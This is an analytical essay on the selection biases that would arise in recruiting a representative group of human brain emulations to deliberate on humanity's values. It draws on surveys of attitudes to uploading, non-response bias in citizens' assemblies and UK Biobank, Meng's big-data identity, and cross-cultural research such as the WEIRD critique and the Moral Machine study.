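The evidence on religion is harder to interpret. More religious Americans disapproved more, even after the researchers took account of purity. In Finland, religious visitors to the Espoo library also approved less, by 0.18 points for each point of religiosity, but purity and respect for authority accounted for the difference once the researchers added moral attitudes to the model. Later papers summarise this as an effect found in the United States but not in Finland, and Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that religion means something different in such a secular country. The contrast matters more to a psychologist than to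 someone assembling a representative group, because if religious Finns stay away, the group loses them whether the reason is religion or the attitudes that go with it.

A broader American survey complicates this further. In February 2024 Qualtrics questioned 1,015 adults, using quotas to match the population on sex, age, race, education, income and region. They rated their support for developing uploading technology from 0 to 4, and the average was 1.72, slightly on the side of opposition. Men, younger people and those who followed science news supported it more, and richer people slightly less. Neither religion nor political ideology predicted support once the other factors were controlled for. The question was about developing the technology, which a devout person might support for medical reasons while disapproving of the scientist in the story.

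Belief in an afterlife may matter more than religion in general. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) reports on 1,007 native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer research surveys. On the seven-point scale, approval of the scientist averaged 4.58 among people who thought death was the end, 4.21 among the unsure and 3.91 among believers in some kind of afterlife. The gap is modest, and many believers approved. But about a third of the sample were atheists and another third agnostics, so the results are weak evidence about the places where most of the world's believers live.

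The same 1,007 people also took personality tests. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) tested a worry in the AI safety literature that uploading would attract callous people who might use it to gain power. They report that Machiavellianism, a tendency towards calculated self-interest and manipulation, predicted approval of uploading and that psychopathy did not. But before collecting the data, they had publicly registered a prediction that psychopathy would have an effect. That effect was weak in their planned model and disappeared when they removed another link that the data hadn't supported. The model fit better when they then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism. The effect of Machiavellianism held up when they varied the model, but its simple correlation with approval was 0.18, compared with 0.15 for psychopathy, which is a small difference.

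A correlation of 0.18 is small, since it means that Machiavellianism accounts for about 3% of the variation in approval. It would matter more if only the keenest people came forward. Assume that both traits follow a bell curve and that one rises with the other in a straight line. The average Machiavellianism of a selected group then exceeds the population's by

correlation × the group's average approval,

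with both traits measured in standard deviations from the population average. The keenest tenth of people would be about 1.75 standard deviations above average in approval, and 0.18 × 1.75 is about 0.32. A member with the group's average score would be more Machiavellian than about 62% of the population. In a group made up of the keenest one in a thousand, the figure would be 73%. Sexual disgust had a stronger correlation with approval, at −0.32, and by the same calculation an average member of the one-in-a-thousand group would be less easily disgusted than about 86% of people.

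This arithmetic assumes that the people who approve most are the ones who would volunteer, and the studies didn't test that.

### From approving to volunteering

Someone can approve of the scientist's choice because they think adults may do as they like with their own bodies, without wanting to do the same. Disapproval is probably a better predictor of people's own choices, since someone who thinks the scientist belongs in prison is unlikely to ask for a scan. The attitude studies may therefore be more useful for predicting who would be missing from the group than who would be in it.

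Even stated willingness is a poor guide to what people do. In 2020, Gillett and colleagues advertised a survey on the classified-ads site Craigslist in 36 American cities, with a chance to win a $100 gift card. They kept 1,478 responses, with a median age of 33. The advertisement mentioned "brain freezing", which may have attracted people who were already curious, and the researchers worked for a foundation with an interest in the practice. About 48% of respondents called preservation an exciting idea they meant to look into, and 6% said they intended to be preserved. Of that 6%, about four in five had taken no steps to arrange it. If 6% of American adults really meant to be preserved, that would be about 15 million people, roughly 5,000 times the number worldwide who had made arrangements.

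The most direct evidence about wanting a longer life comes from Britain. For Theos and the Faraday Institute's *Scientific Immortality* (2022), the polling firm YouGov asked 5,153 people whether they would like to live forever if scientists could engineer it. A quarter of men and 12% of women said yes, and younger people were more likely to say yes. Men outnumber women by nearly three to one among Alcor's patients, so the two-to-one difference in the poll would explain only part of that imbalance. The rest could come from money, the technical culture around cryonics or the age of Alcor's records.

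All of these people were thinking about a benefit to themselves, but the organisers of a long reflection could present deliberating as a public duty and offer a free scan after natural death and a fixed term of service. That offer might appeal to people who would never buy cryonics, including some who don't want to live forever. In the Craigslist survey, 44% said they would be significantly more likely to sign up for preservation if they could specify the conditions of their revival. People might accept the job more readily if they could insist on being switched off at the end of their term.

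Others would be put off by a sense of duty to their families. The most common worry in the same survey, selected by 45% of respondents, was that their loved ones wouldn't be there when they woke up. The separation would be stranger for a deliberator, who would work for a century while her children barely aged. People with close families may refuse for that reason even if they have no objection to uploading. The group might then include few parents, even though it would have to decide what humanity owes its children.

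### What volunteers might want

A person's reason for joining could affect how they deliberate, and the obvious reason is survival. In the Craigslist survey, 44% of respondents said they would take another hundred years of youth if they could, and 26% said they would live indefinitely. The deliberators' conflict of interest over switching emulations off would be strongest for someone who had joined to stay alive.

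Fear of death seems to matter less than one might expect. In one of the Finnish library studies, people with more anxiety about death approved of uploading slightly more, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for purity and sexual disgust. The study also reports that people who condemn suicide approved more, but this result may be reversed, because the description of the questionnaire says that high scores meant accepting suicide. Among the Craigslist respondents, fear of death had almost no correlation (0.03) with excitement about preservation.

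About 45% of the Craigslist respondents wanted to see what the future will be like. They were more likely to find preservation exciting, though the correlation was only 0.16. A curious deliberator has no obvious reason to favour her own interests. But 53% of people with high incomes for their age wanted to see the future, compared with 37% of those with low incomes for their age. Recruiting curious people would therefore bring back some of the selection by wealth that free scans were meant to remove.

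Some people would want to be scanned to gain influence. Laakasuo and colleagues speculate that Machiavellian people see uploading as a way to control others, and that some of them use talk of the greater good as cover. Their data can't show this, because they didn't ask participants why they approved of uploading. The worry is still stronger for deliberators than for cryonics customers, because a place in the group would offer a say in humanity's future, while a cryonics contract gives no power over anyone. An applicant who wanted that say for selfish reasons would have a strong incentive to claim to be acting for others.

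Other volunteers would sincerely want to help humanity. Schons writes that he began studying brain emulation mainly to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, although he is now less certain that it would help. He is a researcher, not a candidate for scanning, so his case shows only that the idea can attract people for unselfish reasons. Pollsters could find out fairly cheaply how common such motives are among the public. They could offer one random sample a hypothetical free scan for their own survival, offer another a scan in order to deliberate for humanity, and compare how many people accept. None of the surveys discussed here asked about being scanned to deliberate for humanity.

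## What refusals do to a representative sample

Suppose a sponsor makes scans free, and the organisers invite people at random from the whole world so that the group doesn't depend on who is rich or keen on cryonics. This is hard because nobody has a list of all 8.2 billion people. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, point out that even official registers may leave out immigrants, homeless people and residents of informal settlements. The organisers of one global citizens' assembly used satellite images to spread their invitations. Even if everyone has the same chance of getting a letter, most people will say no, and the group will depend on who says yes.

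### How refusals skew a random sample

A person's response propensity is the probability that they accept an invitation to take part. If propensity had nothing to do with people's views, refusals would waste postage and do no other harm, because the acceptors would still be a random sample. Non-response bias arises when acceptors differ from refusers on the matter in question. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit the statistician Jelke Bethlehem with a short formula for it:

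bias ≈ covariance of propensity and value ÷ mean propensity

The value is whatever the organisers want the group to match. The covariance measures how much propensity and value rise and fall together, and it equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

If half of the population is religious and accepts invitations at a rate of 1%, while the other half accepts at 5%, the mean propensity to accept is 3%. If each believer is coded as 1 and everyone else as 0, the average product of this value and the propensity is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. The product of their averages is 0.5 × 0.03, or 0.015. The covariance is therefore −0.01, and dividing it by the mean propensity of 0.03 gives a bias of minus one-third. Believers are half of the population but only a sixth of those who accept. A direct count confirms this, since a million invitations would bring in 5,000 believers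 and 25,000 other people.

Low acceptance is dangerous because the formula divides by mean propensity. If the two halves accepted at 51% and 55%, the gap would still be four percentage points, but believers would make up 48% of the acceptors.

### Who says yes

Few people invited to join a citizens' assembly accept. Spada and Peixoto looked at 343 cases in an OECD database and found a median acceptance rate of 4%. Nine in ten cases were below 11%, and only four cases were above 40%. These figures are rough, because about half of the cases in the database give no rate and organisers count acceptances differently. For example, recruiters for a British assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people. The acceptance rate was 55% if it counts the 2,742 who expressed interest in principle, or 23% if it counts only the 1,155 who agreed to enter the pool.

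*Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (Jacquet, 2017) studied three Belgian assemblies, each with an acceptance rate of about 3%. In one of them, volunteers called 115 randomly chosen telephone numbers in a small municipality, and three of the people they reached turned up. The organisers filled the other 44 places with friends, relatives and people who had answered advertisements.

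Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had refused. Some had conflicting plans or preferred to concentrate on their private lives. Others disliked public meetings, doubted their own competence, felt alienated from politics or expected the assembly to change nothing. Earlier research he reviews found that participants tend to be better educated, older, more often male and more interested in politics than average, though these differences are smaller than in ordinary political activity. An American forum also attracted people who especially valued discussion. That bias would be awkward in deliberators who might have to judge how much a century of discussion is worth.

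Medical research has the same problem on a larger scale. UK Biobank, a British health study, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 to answer questions, give samples and be measured. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) reports that 5.45% took part. The rate was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived, and 9% among people aged 60 or over and 3% among those in their early forties. Women took part more often than men, whereas most cryonicists are men. So the direction of the bias seems to depend on what the invitation offers, and an appeal to help humanity might attract different people from an offer of survival.

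### What a quota cannot repair

Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually correct for uneven acceptance with quotas. In the example, they would reserve half the seats for believers. The group would then contain the right number of believers, but all of them would come from the 1% who were willing to let someone scan their brain.

Suppose that four-fifths of believers think the body must stay whole after death, and the rest think it no longer matters. Both views are compatible with an overall acceptance rate of 1%:

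| View of the body | Share of all believers | Acceptance rate | Share of believers who accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must stay whole | 80% | 0.25% | 20% |
| No longer matters | 20% | 4% | 80% |

If a group of ten had five believers, four of those five would typically think that the body no longer matters, compared with one in a representative sample of five believers. The quota corrects the number of believers, but the group still badly misrepresents their views.

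The organisers could add a quota for views about the body, which would remove this error. But the strict believers who accepted would still differ from those who refused. They might trust scientists more, or care less about what their families think. However many traits the organisers record, some people who share all of them will accept and others will refuse, and the quotas work only if that choice is unrelated to the views that matter. Sverchkov writes in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse* that surveys often violate this kind of assumption.

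Men aged 70 to 74 in UK Biobank died at a rate 46% below that of other men their age, and women at a rate 56% below that of other women their age. Quotas for age and sex would not have reduced this gap. Part of it is presumably due to seriously ill people staying at home, but illness is also a reason for refusing that age and sex don't capture.

Correcting for who takes part can remove much of a sample's bias, so *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations*, a blog post about choosing assemblies by lottery, goes too far in calling quotas "no more than cosmetics". *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared UK Biobank's volunteers with the British census, then gave more weight to the kinds of people who had rarely taken part. On average, the weights removed 87% of the error in the relationships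 between pairs of traits, such as having a job and being in poor health. They still removed about 69% when the researchers left the two traits being tested out of the weighting.

The lower figure is the better guide to unrecorded beliefs, and even it may well be too optimistic. Jobs, health, education and housing are closely related, whereas a person's view of the soul is probably much harder to predict from a census form.

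More sophisticated lotteries have the same problem. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) presents one that gives everyone in the population a nearly equal chance of a seat, despite differences in how likely they are to accept an invitation. Nobody can observe those likelihoods, so the method must estimate them from recorded traits. A theorem in Procaccia's lecture slides, *Sortition* (2022), makes the assumption explicit by giving the same likelihood to any two people whose recorded traits match.

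Quotas also give people a reason to lie. In the example, a believer who accepts is five times as likely to get a seat as a non-believer who accepts, so an atheist who badly wanted a seat could claim to believe. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition (2025)* cites a formal result that very unequal chances of selection create such incentives.

### Why a million volunteers would not help

If scans became cheap, a million people might volunteer, and it would be tempting to expect their peculiarities to average out. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out why they wouldn't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, takes the covariance formula, replaces each person's propensity with whether they actually took part, and arrives at

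error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the population size, n is the number who take part, σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the answer. The identity needs no assumptions about how people came to take part, because it only rearranges the definition of the error. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. If a fraction f of the population takes part, the standard deviation of taking part is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this by f, the mean of taking part, gives √((1 − f) / f), the middle term.

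Meng then asks how large a genuine random sample would have to be to do equally well. The squared error of a random sample of k people is about σ²/k, so setting the two errors equal gives

k ≈ n / (N − n) ÷ ρ²

With 8.2 billion people, a million volunteers and a correlation of 0.001, the ratio of volunteers to everyone else is about 0.000122. Dividing that by the square of the correlation, 0.000001, shows that the million volunteers are worth a random sample of about 122 people.

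A correlation of 0.001 between volunteering and opinion matters when only one person in 8,200 takes part, because the largest possible correlation is then small. On a question that divides humanity evenly, it could not exceed 0.011 even if every volunteer came from the same side. It reaches 0.001 if people on one side are only about 20% more likely to volunteer than people on the other, and the volunteers then split 54.5 to 45.5. A pollster who mistook them for a random sample would claim to be accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point, but would be wrong by four and a half points.

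Meng found a correlation of this sort in a large survey before the 2016 American presidential election. Donald Trump's voters were slightly less likely to report their choice, with a correlation of about −0.005. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. He could calculate this only because the election revealed the true vote, whereas no election will reveal what humanity would value after long reflection. A sample includes only people who took part, so it cannot by itself show how they differ from those who didn't. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, 2026) explain that every method of correcting such data therefore needs outside information or an assumption about the people who are missing.

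*Big data, big problems (2021)* replies to an article that used Meng's identity to criticise two huge surveys about Covid vaccination. It objects that the identity ignores errors other than sampling bias, and argues that a biased survey can still be good at detecting trends. Both points are fair, but neither helps the organisers much. They want to know where humanity stands rather than how its views are changing, and any volunteers who lied about their faith would add an error that the identity leaves out.

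In a group of ten people, chance typically produces an error of 16 points on an evenly divided question. A bias of four and a half points would therefore be hardly noticeable, but the 33-point bias in the example would be noticeable. Comparing the verdicts of several groups would not reveal bias, because it shifts every group in the same direction.

### Why more people would refuse a scan

An assembly member gives up a few weekends, and a UK Biobank participant gives up part of a day. A healthy person who accepted a destructive scan would be agreeing to die. That alone should push acceptance well below 4%, unless the organisers wait to scan people until they have died of other causes.

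Even then, many people would object to what happens to the body. Jewish and Islamic traditions call for prompt burial of the whole body. Many authorities in both religions make an exception for organ donation because it saves a life, but they might not extend it to slicing up a brain for research. Other believers would object to the emulation itself, however gently the brain was scanned. Someone who thinks that a person is an immortal soul may regard the program as a counterfeit.

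Some people would object to the task itself. To someone who believes God has already revealed how people should live, asking ten programs to work it out is pointless or worse. If people refuse on these grounds, the sample loses one of the main positions the deliberators ought to hear, that human reflection should not have the final say. The covariance in the bias formula is likely to be large when people refuse because of the belief under discussion, but nobody has measured how large. In the attitude surveys, believers in an afterlife were only modestly less approving of uploading, so acceptance rates of 1% and 5% may exaggerate the difference.

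Secular people have their own reasons to refuse. Whoever holds the template could run it without permission, make a thousand copies or subject one to endless pain, and the original person might be dead and unable to object. People with good reason to distrust governments and laboratories would probably worry about this most. They include many members of persecuted minorities, and losing their experience would harm a long reflection most.

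A few of the reasons Jacquet heard for refusing would carry less weight. People emulated after death would have no scheduling conflicts, and few people could complain that deciding humanity's future has too little impact. But self-doubt would surely be worse, since a woman who feels unqualified to discuss her town's budget is unlikely to feel qualified to settle humanity's values.

Recruitment would also have several stages, and people could drop out at each. A deliberator would have to answer a letter, pass medical tests, perhaps talk it over with her family, and then sign the final consent form. *Quantifying bias in psychological and physical health in the UK Biobank* describes how UK Biobank later invited some of its participants back for imaging, including of the brain, so those who came had volunteered twice.

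### Making the offer easier to accept

None of the three Belgian assemblies paid its members. Payment would make it easier for poor people to take part, but it works best on people who have no deep objection. Suppose a population has equal numbers of believers and non-believers, and payment raised acceptance from 5% to 15% among non-believers and from 1% to 2% among believers. Overall acceptance would nearly triple, but believers' share of those who accept would fall from 17% to 12%. Spada and Peixoto say nobody knows what new biases large incentives would create in assemblies. Paying poor people to accept a fatal scan would also be exploitation, even if it improved the sample.

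Scanning people only after natural death would remove the worst of the harm to them. But most candidates would then have died old, and dementia would rule out many of them. Technicians also have to preserve a brain soon after death, which is much easier in a well-equipped city hospital than in a Javanese village. The organisers could sign people up at every age, but they would have to wait decades to scan most of the young ones, and the few who died early would not be typical of their generation.

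A scan that left the brain unharmed would let people take part without dying and supervise how the operators treated their emulations, but no such scanner exists. Wyeth's plan to train an emulation on data from a living brain might also allow this if it worked. Either method would address the objection to cutting up the body, but not the objections about souls, revelation and misuse.

The organisers could also go back to people who ignored or declined the first letter. In *Overcoming hurdles to participation*, the German organiser ifok describes visiting such people at home. Its staff analysed more than 800 refusals and concluded that many came from specific needs that organisers can meet. It reports that some people changed their minds on the doorstep, though it sells this service and so has an interest in reporting success. Appeals to duty may also help, particularly with parents, who are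 scarce among cryonicists. *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025), a study of one unusual assembly, found that parents gave more weight than others to a duty to honour their selection.

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, note that extraordinary efforts to persuade reluctant people may increase the bias in some survey estimates. Doorstep visits might persuade busy people but not the devout, which would affect the sample in the same way as payment. Talking someone into giving up their brain is also a more serious matter than talking them into a free weekend of discussion.

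### Scanning people against their will

A more drastic answer is to make service compulsory, as it is for juries. If everyone chosen by lottery had to accept, everyone's propensity to accept would be 100% and the bias from refusals would vanish. But compulsion is less effective in practice. Spada and Peixoto cite research showing that American juries often over-represent white, older and better-educated people.

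The comparison with juries also fails morally. Jury duty takes days or weeks of a person's time, whereas conscripting someone for a destructive scan would mean killing her, and no gain in representativeness could justify that. Scanning her after death against her known wishes would be less terrible, but it would still override her choice about her own body and, in the eyes of some believers, defile it.

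Scanning someone who refused would also create a new person who had never agreed to exist in a computer. Suppose the authorities scanned a man who believed that emulation was a sin. They would be doing what he most objected to in order to give the group a true representative of the refusers. If the emulation was faithful, it would wake up with the same belief and could do little except comply, refuse to speak or ask the operators to switch it off.

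So consent has to come first, even if that makes the group less representative. Consent to a scan cannot cover everything that happens over the next century, so the emulations should also be free to leave. Departures can skew the group just as refusals do, because those who leave may be the ones who most dislike where the discussion is going.

A government could more reasonably compel people to fill in a form. Britain's 2011 census had a response rate of 95%, according to van Alten and colleagues. A survey of values with a similar response rate would let the organisers compare the answers of acceptors and refusers and calculate the covariance directly, at least for the questions on the form. Compulsory questions about faith would raise further objections, and the British census makes its question on religion voluntary. The answers would also show only what refusers think today, not what they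 would have concluded after a hundred years of argument.

Once the organisers knew how refusers' answers differed from volunteers' answers, they could look for volunteers who answered as the refusers did. For some views, there may be no such volunteers. A person who sincerely believes that every scan is a grave sin will almost certainly refuse, and quotas and lotteries can select only from people who agree to take part.

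*Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* proposes dropping the quotas, drawing members at random and counting everyone who declines as an "absent member". The absent members' characteristics and reasons for declining would be published, so the public could see who was missing and decide whether the body deserved any authority. At an acceptance rate of 3%, a group planned for 100 deliberators would have three emulations and 97 absent members.

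## How far one culture's values can stand in for the rest

Even a worldwide lottery would miss the people who refuse, and the organisers might never hold one, because recruiting people who live near the scanning laboratory would be much easier. Recruiting locally would do little harm if people everywhere had much the same values. For decades, most psychologists worked as if the people near their own laboratories could represent everyone.

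### Where psychology found its people

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, asked whether psychologists could safely generalise from their usual subjects to all people. They cite a count of articles in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% of the subjects were American and 96% came from Western industrialised countries, where 12% of the world's people live. They called such subjects WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. In the main journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

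A narrow sample can still be close to average, so "The Weirdest People in the World?" compares WEIRD people (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) with others wherever suitable experiments were available. WEIRD people were often at one extreme. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. Americans also tend to group a notebook with a magazine, because they belong to the same category. Chinese subjects were more likely to group the notebook with a pencil, because people use them together.

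Moral reasoning also differs between cultures. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral reasoning in levels, with abstract principles of justice and individual rights at the top. An analysis of studies from 27 countries found top-level reasoning in every urban Western sample and in none of the small-scale societies. Faculty members at Kuwait University scored lower than typical Western adults, so a lack of schooling can't be the whole explanation. Many people outside the West, and religious conservatives within it, also judge acts by the duties that come with a person's role and by whether they degrade something holy.

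Henrich and colleagues found similarities too. People in very different societies recognise the same basic facial expressions, and students from a wide range of industrialised countries were about equally willing to punish freeloaders. Henrich and colleagues used whatever studies were available, so their comparisons can't establish what share of human psychology varies. They also left out personal values, because researchers already expected those to differ between societies. Deliberators' values matter more than how they see optical illusions, so the case against recruiting from one culture needs other evidence.

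### Sharing money and crashing cars

In the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum of money and offers a share of it to another. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A purely selfish second player would accept any offer, so a selfish first player who expected this would offer almost nothing. University students offer 40–45% on average, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time.

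*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports results from this game and two others in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries, including foragers, herders and slash-and-burn farmers. No society behaved entirely selfishly, but the societies differed much more than groups of students do. The Machiguenga of Peru offered 26% on average and refused only one of 21 offers. Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from cooperating in daily life. A player's sex, age, education and wealth did not consistently predict how they played. But offers did vary within one people, the Hadza foragers of Tanzania, who offered 40% on average in a large camp and 27% in a small one.

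In a later round of experiments, players in almost half of the societies also became more likely to refuse offers as the amount rose above an equal split, which a student in Chicago would probably find baffling. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggest that such results may reflect different interpretations of the situation rather than deep psychological differences. Someone who sees a large gift as a debt might refuse it without caring any less about fairness. If Baumard and Sperber are right, deliberators from different cultures might agree once they had explained to each other how they interpreted a situation. But someone in the group would have to know the other interpretation to explain it.

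*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the largest study of values by country, used a website about driverless cars. Visitors saw a car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in features such as size, age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing the road legally. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million decisions. Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were spared 49 percentage points more often than old ones.

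The researchers then sorted 130 countries by their people's answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one combines Latin America with France and some of its former territories. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern one. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Across 72 countries, those culturally further from the United States tended to give answers that differed more from American ones, with a correlation of 0.49.

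The clusters differ mainly in how much weight people give each consideration. A group of ten Californians might therefore list most of the considerations that matter to humanity and still get the trade-offs between them wrong, which would matter a lot in a long reflection.

The site's users had selected themselves. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and only 27% of those who gave their details were women. The site was available in ten languages, but not in Hindi, Bengali, Swahili or Indonesian. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the population on sex, age, income and education, the order of preferences hardly changed, but reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. If the site attracted similar people everywhere, its results probably understate how much whole populations differ. They may also understate the differences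 within each country. Age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to users' answers, but people who had never been online couldn't take part.

### Differences between countries and within them

The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and much else. The psychologist Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues used its answers to build a measure of cultural distance, which Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024) describe in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*. It adapts a formula from population genetics. For two equally large countries and a single question, the simplest version is

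distance = (D − d) ÷ D

Here D is the chance that two people drawn at random from the combined population give different answers, and d is the same chance for two people from the same country, averaged over the two countries. The distance is the share of all disagreement that comes from differences between the countries. It is 0 if both countries have the same mix of answers, and 1 if everyone within each country gives the same answer but the two countries' answers differ.

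Suppose 80% of people in one country say yes to a question and 40% do in another. Two people from the first country disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32, and two people from the second with probability 0.48, so the average, d, is 0.40. In the combined population 60% say yes, so D is 0.48. The distance is 0.08 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.17. Although the countries differ by 40 points, five-sixths of the disagreement is within countries.

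Awad and colleagues used this measure to compare 72 countries with the United States, and none was more than about 0.25 away. Two countries would be that far apart if they split 75–25 and 25–75 on every question. So even for the United States and the most culturally distant country in the data, roughly three-quarters of the variation is within the two countries rather than between them.

That is an average over many questions, and some divide countries much more sharply. If 95% of people in one country and 15% in another believed that nobody can be good without God, the distance on that question would be about 0.65. A group of ten drawn only from the second country would typically include one or two people who held the belief, while a group drawn from both would include five or six.

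Giving each country one seat would be a poor way to capture this variety. A group of ten is too small to include every country, and a group large enough to do so would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as many seats as India. More importantly, a single member can represent only one side of a country's disagreements. Indonesia's seat could go to Sri, the rice farmer, or to a secular software engineer in Jakarta, and on many questions that choice would matter more than which country got the seat.

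The formula also shows how much national quotas can help. If the two equally large countries each receive half the seats, the typical chance error is √(1 − distance) times what it would be if everyone were drawn from the combined population. That reduces the error by only 9% at a distance of 0.17, but by about 40% on the question about God. Quotas are worth having for questions like that one, but they do little for the average question.

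Schooling is one source of the variation within countries. Henrich and colleagues report that Americans with a college education reason about morality almost entirely in terms of harm, rights and fairness, while those without one also appeal to community and divinity. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that wealth and higher education may make people in different countries more alike, and point out that more than 700 million adults have never been to school. If the organisers filled every country's seat with a graduate, the group might reason in similar ways despite its range of nationalities. People who share a religion also tend to be culturally similar across countries, which supports the idea that a Javanese Muslim could speak for a Moroccan one. Seats should therefore be allocated by religion, schooling and livelihood as well as nationality.

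### Experiments that found little difference

*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) provides the best evidence that culture matters less than all this suggests. It repeated 28 published psychology experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. Results differed little between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples, and the size of a result depended more on the experiment than on where it took place.

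Schimmelpfennig and colleagues re-examined these data. They have a stake in the question, because their group includes Muthukrishna and the three researchers who wrote the original WEIRD paper. They found that 39% of the participants were American, and that the rest also came from universities or from Amazon's website for small paid tasks. The original analysis divided countries into two classes, grouping Chile with Germany and Sweden but not with nearby Uruguay. Simulations showed that a study of this design would often miss real cultural differences. Nearly half of the 28 effects also failed to appear when Klein and colleagues repeated the experiments, and an effect that doesn't exist can't vary between countries. But when Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reanalysed the data with better measures of culture, the conclusions hardly changed. *Many Labs 2* is therefore weak evidence that people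 are alike, and it doesn't support the view that they are very different.

It is also weaker evidence about values than about the effects it tested. Such experiments usually measure how much people's answers change when the situation changes. If rewording a question raised support for assisted dying from 20% to 30% in one country and from 70% to 80% in another, the effect would be the same size in both, but the countries would still disagree about assisted dying.

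The result is still mildly encouraging for the idea of using a small group. If people everywhere react to evidence and argument in similar ways, a few deliberators could do some of the reasoning for many others, but they would need to start from the range of moral and religious beliefs that people hold.

### Recruiting near the laboratory

Psychologists' samples were narrow mainly because researchers recruited people nearby. In the count that Henrich and colleagues cite, 73% of lead authors worked at American universities and 68% of subjects were American. Ten years after Henrich and colleagues pointed out the problem, Masuda, Batdorj and Senzaki (2020) found, in *Culture and Attention*, that few studies of culture and thinking had gone beyond the G7 and G20 countries. Most samples covered by *The "WEIRDEST" Organizations in the World?*, a 2025 review of research on organisations, still came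 from the United States.

Emulation researchers would have less excuse than psychologists for recruiting only people nearby. A psychologist with a small grant may not be able to afford a trip to Java, but airfare would be a tiny part of the budget for a scan that costs billions. If emulation researchers scanned healthy volunteers, they could fly them in from anywhere. But if they scanned people only after natural death, the need to preserve brains quickly would favour people who died near the laboratories. The engineers would also have to check that each emulation still thought like the original person, which would be easiest if they already knew that person's language, jokes and religion.

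Recruiting more widely would not remove the bias that arises when some people refuse to be uploaded. People who judge acts by purity are more likely to condemn uploading, and moral reasoning about purity and holiness is more common outside the educated West. Volunteers from Java or Nigeria might therefore be the people there whose morality was already closest to the engineers'.

### The language, the agenda and the style of argument

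Even a varied group might deliberate in one culture's way. It would probably work in English, at least at first, and Sri would spend her early years struggling to follow while others decided what to discuss. This disadvantage should fade, since she would have decades to become fluent and translation software could help in the meantime. But decisions made while some members could barely take part might shape everything that came later. Language may matter less for what people value, since Awad and colleagues found the same three clusters of countries among users who had looked only at the pictures.

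The choice of questions can also influence the answers. Moral Machine users seemed to want cars to value women above men and the rich above the poor. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the format produced this apparent preference for inequality, because users had to choose which group would die and could not say that the car should ignore sex or wealth. Deliberators who had to choose between two visions of the future, both written by engineers, would likewise be unable to express a preference that neither vision included.

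The concepts deliberators use can also limit their agenda. According to *From happiness to meaning*, a 2026 review, researchers developed the main scales of well-being mostly with North Americans and Western Europeans. These scales poorly capture ideas such as the African notion of Ubuntu, which places a person's well-being in their community. If the deliberators borrowed a standard definition of well-being when asking how to maximise it, they would already have settled part of the question.

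An attitude may not have the same meaning everywhere. *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, a 2023 paper on a French version of a moral questionnaire, discusses results from Turkey, where people who agreed more with helping everyone impartially also scored higher on psychopathy. This was not the pattern in France or the United States. This single finding may be due to translation, but it should worry anyone who plans to pick deliberators by their support for impartial kindness.

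People also differ in how they argue. Analytic philosophers often strip a case of its context and test a general principle against it, which is close to the reasoning style that makes Westerners outliers. Suppose the group is discussing whether adults may erase their own memories. One member asks whether people have a right to control their own minds, and Sri asks what a daughter owes to the parents she would forget. If the others treat Sri's question as a detail to settle after they agree on the principle, her way of thinking will have little influence, however politely they listen. Kohlberg's ranking would encourage them to treat it that way, because it places reasoning from social roles below reasoning from abstract rights.

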